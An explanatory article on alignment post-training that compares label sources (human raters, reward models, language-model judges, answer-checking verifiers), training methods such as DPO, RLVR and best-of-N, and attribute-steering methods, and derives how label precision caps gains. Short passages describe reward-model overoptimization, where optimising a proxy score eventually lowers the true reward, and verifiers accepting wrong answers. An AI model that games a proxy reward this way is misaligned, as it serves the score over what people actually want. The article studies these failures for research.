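# Reward-model labels and verifier-checked labels in alignment training: when label quality limits the gain

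## Who labels the training data, and how labels are used

After pretraining, a language model continues text. Given a question, it may answer, or it may write more questions, because more questions often follow a question on the internet. Developers turn the model into an assistant through further training, called post-training. Alignment training is the part of post-training that moves the model's behaviour towards what people want. Much of it starts with developers collecting prompts and having a model write several responses to each. They then need to know which responses are good.

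A practitioner with many sampled responses has to decide who or what will judge which ones are good, and how training will use those labels. The field's best-known phrase, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), combines the two decisions, since "human feedback" names a source of labels and "reinforcement learning" names a way of using them. Developers can easily make the decisions separately, because they can use the same labels with several training methods, and most methods work with labels from any source.

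### Where labels come from

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes how human raters labelled one of Nvidia's datasets. Each rater saw a prompt and two responses, scored both responses on a five-point scale for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and then said which was better and by how much, with no option to call a tie. For most tasks, three to five raters worked independently. Their raw preferences agreed only moderately, at 0.489 on a weighted version of Cohen's kappa, a statistic that is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Keeping the three most similar preferences per task, and dropping tasks where even those were far apart, raised the figure to 0.843. The higher figure describes only the filtered data, not how well the raters agreed overall.

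Human labeling is slow and expensive, so developers train a reward model to predict people's judgements. The model takes a prompt and a response and outputs a score for how good the response is, or several scores, one per attribute. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer that produces a number.

A Bradley–Terry reward model learns from comparisons. It takes its name from a statistical model in which every response has a hidden score *r*, and the probability that a rater prefers response 1 to response 2 is σ(*r*₁ − *r*₂). The function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a 50% chance, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. For a prompt *x*, a chosen response *y_c* and a rejected response *y_r*, training minimises

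$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big)$$

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between scores, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). A score of 3 therefore means little on its own, and anyone who wants to label responses "high" or "low" has to pick a threshold.

A regression reward model learns to minimise the squared error between its predictions and human ratings, so its output is in the units of the rating scale and can cover several attributes at once. Wang and colleagues compared regression and Bradley–Terry models on the same prompts and responses and found little difference in performance. On RewardBench, a benchmark that tests whether a reward model ranks the better of two responses higher, a regression model trained on helpfulness alone scored 93.0 and the best Bradley–Terry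 model trained from scratch scored 92.7. Ratings and preferences do capture somewhat different things, though. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, raters consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases.

Developers can also skip the reward model and prompt a capable general-purpose model, known as a language-model judge, to grade responses. For *Tülu 3*, an openly published post-training recipe, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o rate four responses to each prompt from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. They averaged the ratings, then labelled the top response "chosen" and a random lower-rated one "rejected". When they tried five judges on the same 10,000 prompts, the resulting models averaged between 56.6 and 57.3 across their benchmarks. The similar scores could mean that all five judges are good or that they share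 the same blind spots. Lambert's book cites work showing that language models are inconsistent evaluators and tend to prefer their own responses to those of other models.

A verifier is usually a program that checks a response against a reference answer, a set of tests, or an explicit constraint such as "exactly three paragraphs". For mathematics, the verifier in *Tülu 3* extracts the final answer and compares it with the answer key. For code, a verifier typically runs the generated code against unit tests. A language model that is given the reference and compares the response with it is usually called a model-based verifier.

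The term "verifier" can be confusing. The paper that introduced GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school mathematics problems, used it for a trained model that predicts whether a solution is correct. Lambert's book classifies such models as outcome reward models, which is the better name because they learn from checked answers but only predict correctness when labelling.

"Synthetic" causes similar trouble because it means that a machine made the data or the label but doesn't indicate whether the label is right. A GPT-4o rating is synthetic, and so is a match between a model's final answer and a textbook's, in the sense that no person looked at the response. These two labels go wrong in different ways and at different rates, and calling both "synthetic" hides that difference, which is what a practitioner most needs to know.

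### What a label stands in for

The true reward is the quality the designer wants, and the proxy reward is the score that training uses in its place. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) uses "gold reward" for a score that perfectly reflects what users prefer, and treats every learned reward model as a noisy approximation of it.

Nobody can observe the true reward directly, so the gap between it and a reward model's score is hard to study. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as a stand-in for the true reward. They labelled 100,000 comparisons with it and trained smaller reward models on those labels, which let them track both scores while optimising for the smaller model's score. The stand-in's score rose and later fell. *Revisiting scaling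 laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses the same setup with a 70-billion-parameter model as the stand-in.

Labels from verifiers can also be wrong. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) distinguish the reward a designer intends from the reward a verifier gives, and point out that defining the intended reward as "the final answer is correct" is already a choice. A designer who cares about valid reasoning would count a right answer reached through flawed steps as an error, but an answer key can't detect it. Answer keys also contain mistakes, and the survey reports that 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a set of programming problems, are wrong. A test suite checks a program on only some of its possible inputs. Even a proof checker certifies only that a proof establishes a formal statement, and the person who wrote that statement may not have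 captured the original problem.

Labels can fail in two directions. A false positive is a bad response that gets a "good" label, and a false negative is a good response that gets a "bad" one. Writing *r\** for the true reward and *r̃* for the label, with 1 for good and 0 for bad, Gupta and Joshi define the rates as

$$\rho^{+} = P(\tilde r = 1 \mid r^{*} = 0), \qquad \rho^{-} = P(\tilde r = 0 \mid r^{*} = 1)$$

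The false-positive rate is the share of bad responses that are accepted, so a rate of 1% does not mean that 1% of accepted responses are bad. The share of accepted responses that are bad also depends on how many responses were bad to begin with.

Measuring a verifier's false-positive or false-negative rate requires knowing which responses are correct, but researchers often have only a stricter checker. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026), a study of faulty verifiers, uses its strict verifier as a practical stand-in for correctness. A measured false-positive rate of zero therefore applies only to the cases generated for the study.

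### What training does with a label

The simplest way to use labels is supervised fine-tuning on selected responses, often called rejection sampling. Developers sample many responses per prompt (Lambert's book gives 10 to 30 or more as common), score them, and fine-tune the model on the best. They can select the best responses for each prompt or across all prompts. In an example from the book with five prompts and four responses each, taking the top response for each prompt covers all five prompts, while taking the top five responses overall drops one prompt and uses another twice. Selecting overall skews the training set towards prompts whose responses tend to score high.

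Once a response makes the cut, fine-tuning treats it as text to imitate. A false positive gets the same treatment as a perfect answer, and the rejected responses teach the model nothing. (A variant called score conditioning keeps the weaker responses and writes each one's scores into the prompt.)

Preference optimisation puts the rejected responses to work by raising the probability of a chosen response relative to a rejected one. The standard method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*. Its loss is

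$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_c) - \Delta(y_r)]\big)\Big], \qquad \text{where } \Delta(y) = \log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,/\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

This looks worse than it is. Take it from the inside out:

- π_θ(*y_c* | *x*) is the probability that the model in training gives to the chosen response, and π_ref(*y_c* | *x*) is the probability that a frozen reference model, normally a copy of the starting model, gives to the same response.
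- Δ(*y_c*), the logarithm of their ratio, is zero if training has not changed that probability, positive if training has raised it, and negative if training has lowered it.
- Δ(*y_r*) does the same for the rejected response, so the subtraction measures how much further the chosen response has moved up than the rejected one.
- β sets the scale of that gap and, through it, how strongly the method holds the model near its starting point.
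- σ turns the gap into a probability that the chosen response wins. This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, with β times the log-ratio in the place of a reward score.
- The symbol 𝔼 means an average over all the pairs in the dataset.

When the model starts as an exact copy of the reference, both ratios equal 1, the gap is 0, and the loss on every pair is log 2, about 0.69. The loss falls as the gap widens.

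Each training step raises the chosen response's probability and lowers the rejected one's, weighting each pair by how much the model's implied scores disagree with the label. This weighting is sensible when the labels are right, but it gives heavy weight to a mislabeled pair that the model already ranks correctly.

Because the loss depends only on the gap between the chosen and rejected responses, it can fall while both become less probable, provided the rejected response drops further. Lambert's book describes this happening in practice and raises the concern that the lost probability moves to responses nobody labelled.

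DPO has no separate reward model in its training loop, but a reward model may still have labeled the preference pairs it trains on. The labels may also have come from a person, a judge, or a verifier that accepted one response and rejected the other.

Reinforcement learning works in a loop. The model writes responses, the labeller scores them, an update makes the better-scoring ones more likely, and the model writes again. Since the responses come from the model in training, they are on-policy data, whereas basic DPO learns from a fixed set of pairs. The usual objective is

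$$\max_{\pi_\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\, y \sim \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

The expression to maximize is the average reward minus a penalty based on KL divergence, which measures how far the trained model's output distribution has moved from the starting model's. Rafailov and colleagues explain that the penalty keeps the trained model among the kinds of responses on which the reward model is accurate, and stops it from collapsing onto a handful of high-scoring answers. The reward *r* can come from a reward model or from a verifier. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert and colleagues replaced the reward model with a verifier, gave 10 points for a verified response and 0 otherwise, and named the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

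The objective has an exact solution, at least on paper:

$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x, y)/\beta}$$

Here *Z*(*x*) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the reward is 1 for accepted responses and 0 for rejected ones, and β is 0.5. Then the ideal model multiplies the odds of any accepted response, including a false positive, against any rejected one by e², or about 7.4.

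Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO from this same formula. They solved it for the reward and substituted the result into the Bradley–Terry model, where *Z*(*x*) cancels because both responses answer the same prompt. In theory, DPO therefore optimizes the same objective as reinforcement learning on a Bradley–Terry reward model, though the two methods differ in data, compute and tuning in practice. Lambert and colleagues ran both on the same prompts and found that PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, performed slightly worse than DPO and took about 28 hours on two machines, compared with 4 hours on one for DPO. They had not tuned the reward model, so the result tells us more about convenience than about the best performance either method can reach.

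Best-of-*N* selection involves no training. The model writes *N* responses to a prompt, and the system returns the one with the highest score, so every query requires generating *N* responses. Gao and colleagues use the formula log *N* − (*N* − 1)/*N* for how far this selection moves the output distribution, measured as KL divergence. It gives about 1.8 for *N* = 16 and only 5.9 for *N* = 1,000. Monteiro Paes and colleagues worked out the largest possible gain in reward for a given KL divergence. In tests on safety and summarisation, best-of-*N* came close to that limit, while DPO and two reinforcement-learning algorithms fell well short. Best-of-*N* is also useful for studying labels, because with no training run to go wrong, a bad pick must come from the scores or from a lack of good candidates.

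### An example with 1,000 answers

Suppose a model has produced 1,000 answers to math problems, 300 of them correct, and a developer can label them with either a reward model or a checker. The reward model labels answers "high" when they score above a threshold, and it gives this label to 90% of the correct answers and 20% of the wrong ones. The checker compares each final answer with a key and accepts 90% of the correct answers and 1% of the wrong ones.

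These numbers are made up for illustration, but they are plausible. Gupta and Joshi report that a rule-based checker had 10.4% false negatives and no false positives on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, while a language model used as the checker had 16.2% false negatives and 33.6% false positives. Trained models can also be too strict: the survey covers a mathematics reward model, AceMath-7B-RM, that passed only 2.0% of wrong responses in one test but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. In the illustrative example, the reward model and the checker accept correct answers at the same rate, so any difference in what they select comes from the wrong answers they accept.

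## Training a model to produce requested attribute scores

The training methods described so far push a model towards responses that score higher. Attribute steering instead trains the model to produce whatever level of an attribute someone requests. This matters most for attributes with no single best value, such as complexity. A beginner who asks what gravity is wants a simple answer, and a physicist may want a complex one.

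Developers have two main ways to make a model produce responses with requested attribute scores. Score conditioning fine-tunes the model on responses with their scores written into the prompt, so that a user can later write in the scores they want. Activation steering changes the model's activations while it generates, without changing its weights. Some of these methods need a label on every training response, while others need no response labels.

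### SteerLM

Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *SteerLM*, set out a recipe for score conditioning with four training steps.

1. Train an attribute predictor on human ratings. Dong and colleagues used Open Assistant, a public dataset of 48,800 conversations in which people had rated each response on 13 attributes. They kept seven, including quality, helpfulness, humour and toxicity, and rescaled each rating to a whole number from 0 to 9. The predictor takes a prompt and a response and writes out the scores as text, such as "quality:6,toxicity:0,humor:9". It is a reward model with several outputs.
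2. Use the predictor to label other datasets. The team ran it over 348,600 conversations from HH-RLHF, an Anthropic preference dataset with no attribute ratings. They also ran it over Open Assistant itself, replacing the human ratings with predicted ones.
3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the base model on the prompt, the scores and the response, in that order.
4. Sample from the fine-tuned model while requesting a quality of 9, have the predictor score the samples, and fine-tune again. This second round uses the scores that each response received, not the scores requested. A response that fell short therefore becomes an example of a lower score, not a false example of a 9.

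At run time, the user writes the desired scores into the prompt. In their main tests, Dong and colleagues requested 9 for quality and helpfulness and 0 for every other attribute.

The training objective in step 3 is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x, v, y) \sim D'} \sum_t \log P_\phi\big(y_t \mid v, x, y_{<t}\big)$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *v* is the string of scores, *y_t* is the response's *t*-th token (a word or piece of a word), and *D′* is the dataset with predicted scores. This is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token, with the scores as extra context. It doesn't reward high scores. The model learns what responses with different scores look like, such as a 9 or a 2, and the user later chooses which scores to request.

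To get better labels for this method, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) collected the *HelpSteer* dataset, in which people rated 37,120 responses from 0 to 4 on five attributes. Helpfulness is overall usefulness, correctness covers factual accuracy and completeness, and coherence covers clarity and consistency. Complexity and verbosity describe a response without measuring its quality. For example, a response with a verbosity of 4 is long-winded or very detailed, which may or may not be what the user wanted.

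One example from the annotation guidelines asks for a two-sentence summary of a passage about blue light. In SteerLM's format, with HelpSteer's five attributes, a good response to it becomes the following training example. (Special markers separate the parts in the real sequence.)

| Part of the sequence | Content | Counts in the loss? |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The passage about blue light, then the request for a two-sentence summary | No |
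| Scores | helpfulness:4,correctness:4,coherence:4,complexity:3,verbosity:2 | No |
| Response | A summary that links blue light to eye damage and explains why screens emit more of it | Yes |

Another response in the guidelines repeats the passage's first sentence. It gets 0 for helpfulness and 1 for correctness, but 4 for coherence because the sentence is clear. Score conditioning can also use this response for training, labeled with its low scores.

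In the experiments, though, Wang and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter predictor on the HelpSteer and Open Assistant ratings, used it to label Open Assistant's responses, and fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter model on only those responses. Every correctness score in the larger model's training data was therefore a prediction about a response that HelpSteer's annotators had never rated. The team also switched from a predictor that writes scores as text to a regression model, which worked better, and dropped step 4 because it added little.

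### How much the scores help

Dong and colleagues added the parts of SteerLM one at a time. GPT-4 graded each model's responses to 80 prompts, and the table gives the model's total score as a percentage of ChatGPT 3.5's.

| Training | Score relative to ChatGPT 3.5 |
|---|---|
| Open Assistant responses without scores | 79.7% |
| With human scores | 96.2% |
| Plus fine-tuning on the 3,400 responses with the highest human quality rating | 98.1% |
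| With predicted scores in place of human ones | 102.7% |
| Plus HH-RLHF and a small dataset about the model's identity | 103.7% |
| Plus step 4 | 104.2% |

Most of the gain came from including scores at all, whether human or predicted. More surprisingly, predicted scores worked better than human ones, even though the predictor learned from those same human ratings. Dong and colleagues argue that annotators make mistakes and use the scale differently, and that the predictor smooths this out. That is plausible, but the experiment showed only that GPT-4 preferred the responses of the model trained on predicted scores. It did not measure the accuracy of either set of labels.

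GPT-4 also tends to favour longer responses, and SteerLM's averaged 1,906 characters against 1,193 for ChatGPT 3.5. Twelve human volunteers ranked SteerLM first as well, with an Elo rating (a score computed from wins and losses) of 1040 against 981 for ChatGPT 3.5. The 95% intervals overlap heavily, so their ranking is weak support for SteerLM's lead.

The HelpSteer experiments had similar results. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades responses from 1 to 10, a model fine-tuned on Open Assistant without attribute scores reached 6.29, and adding the scores raised this to 7.54. Removing the correctness score lowered it to 6.92, a bigger drop than removing any other single attribute caused.

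How closely the model matches the requested level varies a lot by attribute. When Wang and colleagues raised the requested verbosity, the average response grew from 422 to 1,125 characters. Raising the requested complexity increased the reading level only from about grade 8.5 to grade 9.1. Dong and colleagues tested toxicity by scoring responses to 100 provocative prompts with the Perspective API, Google's toxicity classifier. Changing the requested toxicity from 0 to 9, the maximum, raised the average score only from 0.063 to 0.104 on a scale that runs to 1.

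Anyone can check verbosity by counting characters, but correctness is harder to check. When prompted with "correctness:4", the model produces text resembling the responses that the predictor scored 4, including those it scored wrongly, so label errors limit the method.

### Quark and reward bins

SteerLM learns mostly from a fixed set of responses. A slightly older method relies on fresh samples throughout. Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Quark*, trained GPT-2 in a loop:

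1. The model generates responses, and a scorer gives each one a reward. The responses join a growing pool.
2. The algorithm sorts the whole pool by reward and cuts it into *K* equal bins. Each bin has its own token, from *r*₁ for the worst to *r_K* for the best. Lu and colleagues used five bins for toxicity and sentiment.
3. The model trains on responses from every bin, with the bin's token in front of the prompt. In the next round, it generates with the top token in front.

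The objective for the third step is

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{k}\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim D^k}\Big[\log p_\theta(y \mid x, r_k) - \beta \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(p_0(\cdot \mid y_{<t}, x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid y_{<t}, x, r_k)\big)\Big]$$

The first term is SteerLM's objective with a bin token in place of the score string. *D^k* is the set of responses in bin *k*, and training draws from all bins equally often. The second term is a per-token KL penalty that keeps the model near the original model *p*₀.

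Bins are relative to the pool, so the top token doesn't mean the same thing as a SteerLM score of 9. If the pool holds 1,000 responses, the best 200 get the top token, however good or bad they are. After another 1,000 are added, the best 400 get it, and some of the original 200 may have dropped to a lower bin. The standard therefore rises as the model improves. This suits a developer who wants as little toxicity as possible, but it is less useful for requesting a fixed level of an attribute.

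In each round of Quark, a scorer labels the new samples. In the toxicity and sentiment experiments, the scorers were trained classifiers, so all of these labels came from a model. For toxicity, the Perspective API both provided the reward and measured the result. By that measure, the chance that at least one of 25 continuations was toxic fell from 52.0% to 3.5% with Quark, compared with 4.4% after reinforcement learning with PPO.

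Human ratings supported the drop in toxicity but only part of Quark's lead over PPO. Raters judged Quark's text less toxic than the original model's in 21% of comparisons and more toxic in 7%. When they compared Quark with PPO on the same kind of prompts, they judged each method's text less toxic 12% of the time. On creative-writing prompts, they judged Quark's text less toxic in 15% of comparisons and PPO's in 8%.

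### SteerLM 2.0

Plain SteerLM trains on responses that had certain scores, but nothing in its loss checks what the model produces when someone requests them. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, introduced SteerLM 2.0, which trains the model towards an explicit target. Bayes' rule gives the ideal distribution of responses *y* for a prompt *x* and requested scores *a*:

$$P(y \mid a, x) = \frac{P(a \mid x, y)\,P(y \mid x)}{P(a \mid x)} \;\propto\; P(a \mid x, y)\,P(y \mid x)$$

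*P*(*y* | *x*) is the probability that an ordinary fine-tuned model, with no scores in its prompt, writes the response. *P*(*a* | *x*, *y*) is the probability that the attribute predictor assigns to the requested scores, given the prompt and response. The denominator is the same for every response to the prompt, so it only makes the probabilities sum to 1.

Suppose the ordinary model writes response A with probability 0.02 and response B with probability 0.06. (Real responses have far smaller probabilities, but only the ratio matters.) The predictor gives A a 90% chance of having the requested scores and B a 10% chance. Multiplying the two probabilities for each response gives 0.018 for A and 0.006 for B, so the target makes A three times as likely as B, whereas the ordinary model made B three times as likely as A. If the predictor had mistakenly given B 90% too, B would still be three times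 as likely as A under the target.

This has the same form as the exact solution to the reinforcement-learning objective with a KL penalty. Both multiply an existing model's probabilities by a factor that depends on the label.

The loss is the KL divergence from this target to *Q_θ*, the model in training:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{a, x}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(y \mid a, x)\,\|\,Q_\theta(y \mid a, x)\big)$$

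If developers could sample from the target, minimising this loss would be ordinary fine-tuning on the samples. They usually can't, so they sample from an existing SteerLM model, *Q′*, and correct for the difference with weights. NVIDIA's *SteerLM 2.0*, a tutorial for the company's training software, gives the resulting gradient as

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} \approx -\sum_i \big(w'_i - b'_i\big)\, \nabla_\theta \log Q_\theta(y_i \mid a, x), \qquad \text{where } w'_i \propto \frac{P(a \mid x, y_i)\,P(y_i \mid x)}{Q'(y_i \mid a, x)}$$

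The weight *w′ᵢ* is large when the target gives a response a higher probability than the old SteerLM model does, and *b′ᵢ* is a baseline that keeps training stable. Updates raise a response's probability if its weight is above the baseline and lower it if the weight is below. The loss in plain SteerLM only raises the probability of a response given its scores.

Each sampled response needs three numbers: its probability under the ordinary model, its probability under the old SteerLM model, and the probability the predictor assigns to the requested scores. Only the last carries information about quality. People are involved earlier, when they provide the ratings used to train the predictor.

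### Changing activations at run time

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers called an activation, which every layer updates. Activation steering edits these numbers during generation. The simplest version changes an activation *a* to *a* + αθ, where θ is a fixed vector and α sets the strength. Developers often compute θ as the average activation for examples that have an attribute minus the average for examples that lack it.

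Combining several attributes can cause problems. Their vectors can differ greatly in size, so that the largest dominates the others, or they can point in partly opposite directions and partly cancel.

MAT-Steer deals with this by learning when to apply each vector. Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention*, took 500 HelpSteer responses per attribute with a human rating of 3 or 4 as positive examples, and 500 with a rating below 3 as negative ones. They ran these through the model, collected the activations, and learned a vector θ_*t* and a gate *G_t* for each attribute:

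$$f(a) = a + \sum_t G_t(a)\,\theta_t, \qquad G_t(a) = \sigma(w_t a + b_t)$$

Each gate is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the token's activation. Training adjusts the vectors and gates so that steered activations from negative responses are distributed like those from positive ones. It compares whole groups, so it doesn't need a good and a bad response to the same prompt. Extra terms in the loss keep the gates near 0 on positive examples, limit how many vectors act on a token, and push the vectors towards right angles with each other so that they interfere less. In a test on toxic and neutral sentences, the toxicity gate averaged 0.61 on toxic sentences and 0.08 on neutral ones.

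MAT-Steer uses HelpSteer's human labels but splits them into two classes, which loses information. Responses that score 0 for correctness fall in the same class as those that score 2, which HelpSteer defines as a mix of right and wrong. For verbosity, long-winded responses become the positive examples.

Nguyen and colleagues evaluated MAT-Steer by having GPT-4o score responses on all five attributes, and the response with the higher average won. They report that MAT-Steer won 62.9% of comparisons with DPO and 55.8% of those with the strongest rival steering method. Because verbosity and complexity count towards the average, a longer and more difficult response could win without being more helpful or correct.

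K-Steering replaces the separate vectors with one small neural network. In *Beyond Linear Steering*, Oozeer, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained this network to classify the tone or debating style of a response from an activation. At run time, the method calculates which small change to the activation would most raise the classifier's scores for the requested styles, and makes that change. The class labels come from the instructions used to generate the responses, such as to sound like an expert, so nobody has to rate the responses. Oozeer and colleagues do use a model's judgement to set the steering strength, choosing the largest value at which GPT-4o-Mini still grades the steered text as coherent.

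### ORBIT and its comparison with MAT-Steer

Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues (2026) also build their directions from instructions in *ORBIT*. They give the model each question twice, once with an instruction to show an attribute and once with an instruction to do the opposite. For conciseness, one asks for an extremely brief answer and the other for an extremely long one. They subtract the model's activation under the second instruction from its activation under the first, then average the differences over many questions. In their main setup, they record the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything, so the quality of the responses does not affect the direction.

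ORBIT then rotates activations where the other methods add to them. It collects the directions for all requested attributes into one shared subspace and splits each activation *h* into a part inside that subspace, *h*_in, and a remainder, *h*_⊥, which it leaves alone. With **b**_*k* as the unit vector for attribute *k*, the calculation is

$$g_k = \max(0, -h \cdot \mathbf{b}_k), \qquad t = \frac{\sum_k g_k \mathbf{b}_k}{\big\|\sum_k g_k \mathbf{b}_k\big\|}, \qquad h' = \|h_{\text{in}}\|\,t + h_\perp$$

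The gate *g_k* is zero if the token's activation already points towards the attribute, and grows as the activation points further away. If every gate is zero, the activation passes through unchanged. For example, suppose there is a single attribute whose direction is the first axis, and *h*_in is (−3, 4), which has length 5. The gate is 3, the target direction is (1, 0), and the new value is (5, 0), which has the same length but points towards the attribute.

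Ghasemi and colleagues compared ORBIT with MAT-Steer and MSRS, another method that learns from HelpSteer ratings. They asked all three to make Llama 3 8B Instruct more helpful, more coherent and less verbose. GPT-4o scored responses to 500 prompts on HelpSteer's 0–4 scales:

| Method | Helpfulness (higher is better) | Coherence (higher is better) | Verbosity (lower is better here) |
|---|---|---|---|
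| No steering | 3.47 | 3.68 | 2.71 |
| MSRS | 3.26 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| MAT-Steer | 3.23 | 3.46 | 2.89 |
| ORBIT | 3.47 | 3.76 | 2.50 |

ORBIT made responses somewhat shorter and slightly more coherent but did not change helpfulness. MAT-Steer made all three attributes worse, even though Ghasemi and colleagues had reversed its verbosity labels so that short responses were the positive examples.

Human ratings may still be useful for steering despite this result. HelpSteer's responses came from an older Nvidia model, and human annotators gave them an average helpfulness of 2.79. GPT-4o gave Llama 3 a score of 3.47 before any steering. The comparison is loose because the raters differ, but the "positive" examples may have been no better than what Llama 3 already wrote. Learning from them could then have made it less helpful.

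ORBIT also did better on TraitFactory, a benchmark from the same team that covers traits such as empathy, flattery and deception. When the researchers requested two traits at once from Llama 3.1 8B, the average trait score was 1.42 out of 10 without steering, 1.51 with MAT-Steer, 1.58 with K-Steering and 3.08 with ORBIT. GPT-4o-Mini scored the responses. The main TraitFactory tests left out MAT-Steer. For another model's results in those tests, a second judge from a different company ranked the methods in mostly the same order as GPT-4o-Mini.

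### Which methods need labelled responses

A method that changes a model only at run time can still depend on response labels. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) describes a method that optimizes the usual reinforcement-learning objective by adjusting vectors near the model's output layer, without changing the weights. The method uses the reward at run time, so if a reward model supplies the reward, that model's errors also affect the steering.

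| Method | Where labels enter | Where they come from |
|---|---|---|
| SteerLM | Training the predictor, then the scores in each fine-tuning example | People for the predictor, then the predictor |
| Quark | Scoring new samples in every round | Trained classifiers, for toxicity and sentiment |
| SteerLM 2.0 | The weight on each sampled response | A predictor trained on human ratings |
| MAT-Steer | Sorting responses into positive and negative examples | People, for HelpSteer |
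| K-Steering | Training the classifier, then setting the strength | Instructions for the classes, a model for the strength |
| ORBIT | No response labels for the directions | Contrasting instructions |
| *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* | The reward at run time | Whatever supplies the reward |

Instructions can replace ratings when the model can already follow them. A model told to be brief usually writes a brief response, so the difference between the "brief" and "long" activations is a reasonable guide to brevity. But telling a model to be correct doesn't give it facts it lacks, so the corresponding difference in activations might capture honesty or only a confident tone. Ghasemi and colleagues' HelpSteer comparison left correctness out, so it doesn't show whether the approach would work for it. For now, a developer who wants more correct answers needs someone or something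 to check the responses.

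## How label errors limit the gain

A score-conditioned model imitates mislabelled responses along with correctly labelled ones. Under a few assumptions, after one round of training, its accuracy when a user requests "high" responses roughly equals the label precision, the share of responses labelled good that are actually good.

### The precision limit

Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, analyses models that learn by imitating successful attempts, and gives a definition that makes the limit easy to derive. A perfect imitator writes each response as often as it occurs among the successes. Suppose π₀ is the model that wrote the training responses, and *r̃* = 1 means that the labeller called a response "high". Then the trained model is

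$$\pi_{\text{high}}(y \mid x) = P_{\pi_0}(y \mid x,\ \tilde r = 1)$$

Its accuracy is the total probability it gives to correct responses, which are those with a true reward *r\** of 1:

$$\sum_{y:\, r^*(x,y) = 1} \pi_{\text{high}}(y \mid x) = P_{\pi_0}(r^* = 1 \mid x,\ \tilde r = 1)$$

The right-hand side is the label precision for that prompt. Score conditioning also trains on the "low" responses, but they carry a different label, so they don't change what a perfect imitator writes when asked for "high".

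In the example with 1,000 answers, the reward model labels 270 of the 300 correct answers "high", along with 140 of the 700 wrong ones. A model that imitates the answers labelled "high" is therefore right about 66% of the time (270 out of 410). The checker accepts the same number of correct answers but only 7 wrong ones, so a model that imitates the accepted answers is right about 97% of the time (270 out of 277). The table shows the same calculation for harder problems, with the same two labellers.

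| Correct answers among the 1,000 | Labeller | Correct answers labelled "high" | Wrong answers labelled "high" | Label precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | Reward model | 270 | 140 | 66% |
| 300 | Checker | 270 | 7 | 97% |
| 100 | Reward model | 90 | 180 | 33% |
| 100 | Checker | 90 | 9 | 91% |
| 10 | Reward model | 9 | 198 | 4% |
| 10 | Checker | 9 | about 10 | 48% |

Each labeller's error rates stay the same from row to row, but there are more wrong answers for it to accept. Labelling multiplies the ratio of correct to wrong answers by a fixed factor, the labeller's acceptance rate for correct answers divided by its acceptance rate for wrong ones. That factor is 0.9/0.2 = 4.5 for the reward model and 0.9/0.01 = 90 for the checker.

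False negatives matter much less here. A checker that rejected half of the correct answers in the first pool would still have a precision of 96%, because 150 of the 157 answers it accepted would be correct. The training set would, however, be smaller and perhaps unrepresentative.

Training on imperfect labels still helps as long as the multiplier is above 1. With the reward model, accuracy on the harder problems rises from 10% to 33%. If the labeller accepts wrong answers at a higher rate than correct ones on some kind of prompt, the multiplier drops below 1 and training makes the model worse there. Russo proves that exact imitation of successes can't lower the success rate as the labeller defines success, but warns that choosing a proxy for success can speed up improvement while directing it away from the true objective.

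The calculation also treats all the problems as equally hard. Suppose half of the 1,000 answers are to easy problems, with 250 correct, and half are to hard ones, with 50 correct. The reward model's labels still have an overall precision of 66%, but their precision is 82% on the easy problems and 33% on the hard ones. Someone who asks equal numbers of easy and hard questions gets the average of the two, about 58%. The 66% figure is too high for this mix because two-thirds of the "high" labels went to answers to easy problems, which make up only half of the questions.

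Finally, the derivation assumes that the model fits its training data perfectly and samples responses in proportion to its learned probabilities. A poor fit can leave the model below the limit, while sampling differently can raise it above.

### When a model can beat its labels

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Transcendence* that a model trained to imitate several experts can't outperform the best of them if it samples from its learned probabilities, because its output is an average of theirs. This limit doesn't apply at a lower temperature, which makes the model favour its most probable options. Near zero, the model almost always picks the most probable option (greedy decoding), which works like a majority vote among the experts.

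Zhang and colleagues tested this with small language models trained on records of human chess games. A model trained only on games by players rated up to 1000 reached a rating of about 1500 at a temperature of 0.001, as did one trained on games by players rated up to 1300. A model trained on games by players rated up to 1500 did not outperform those players. They attributed this to less diversity in its training data.

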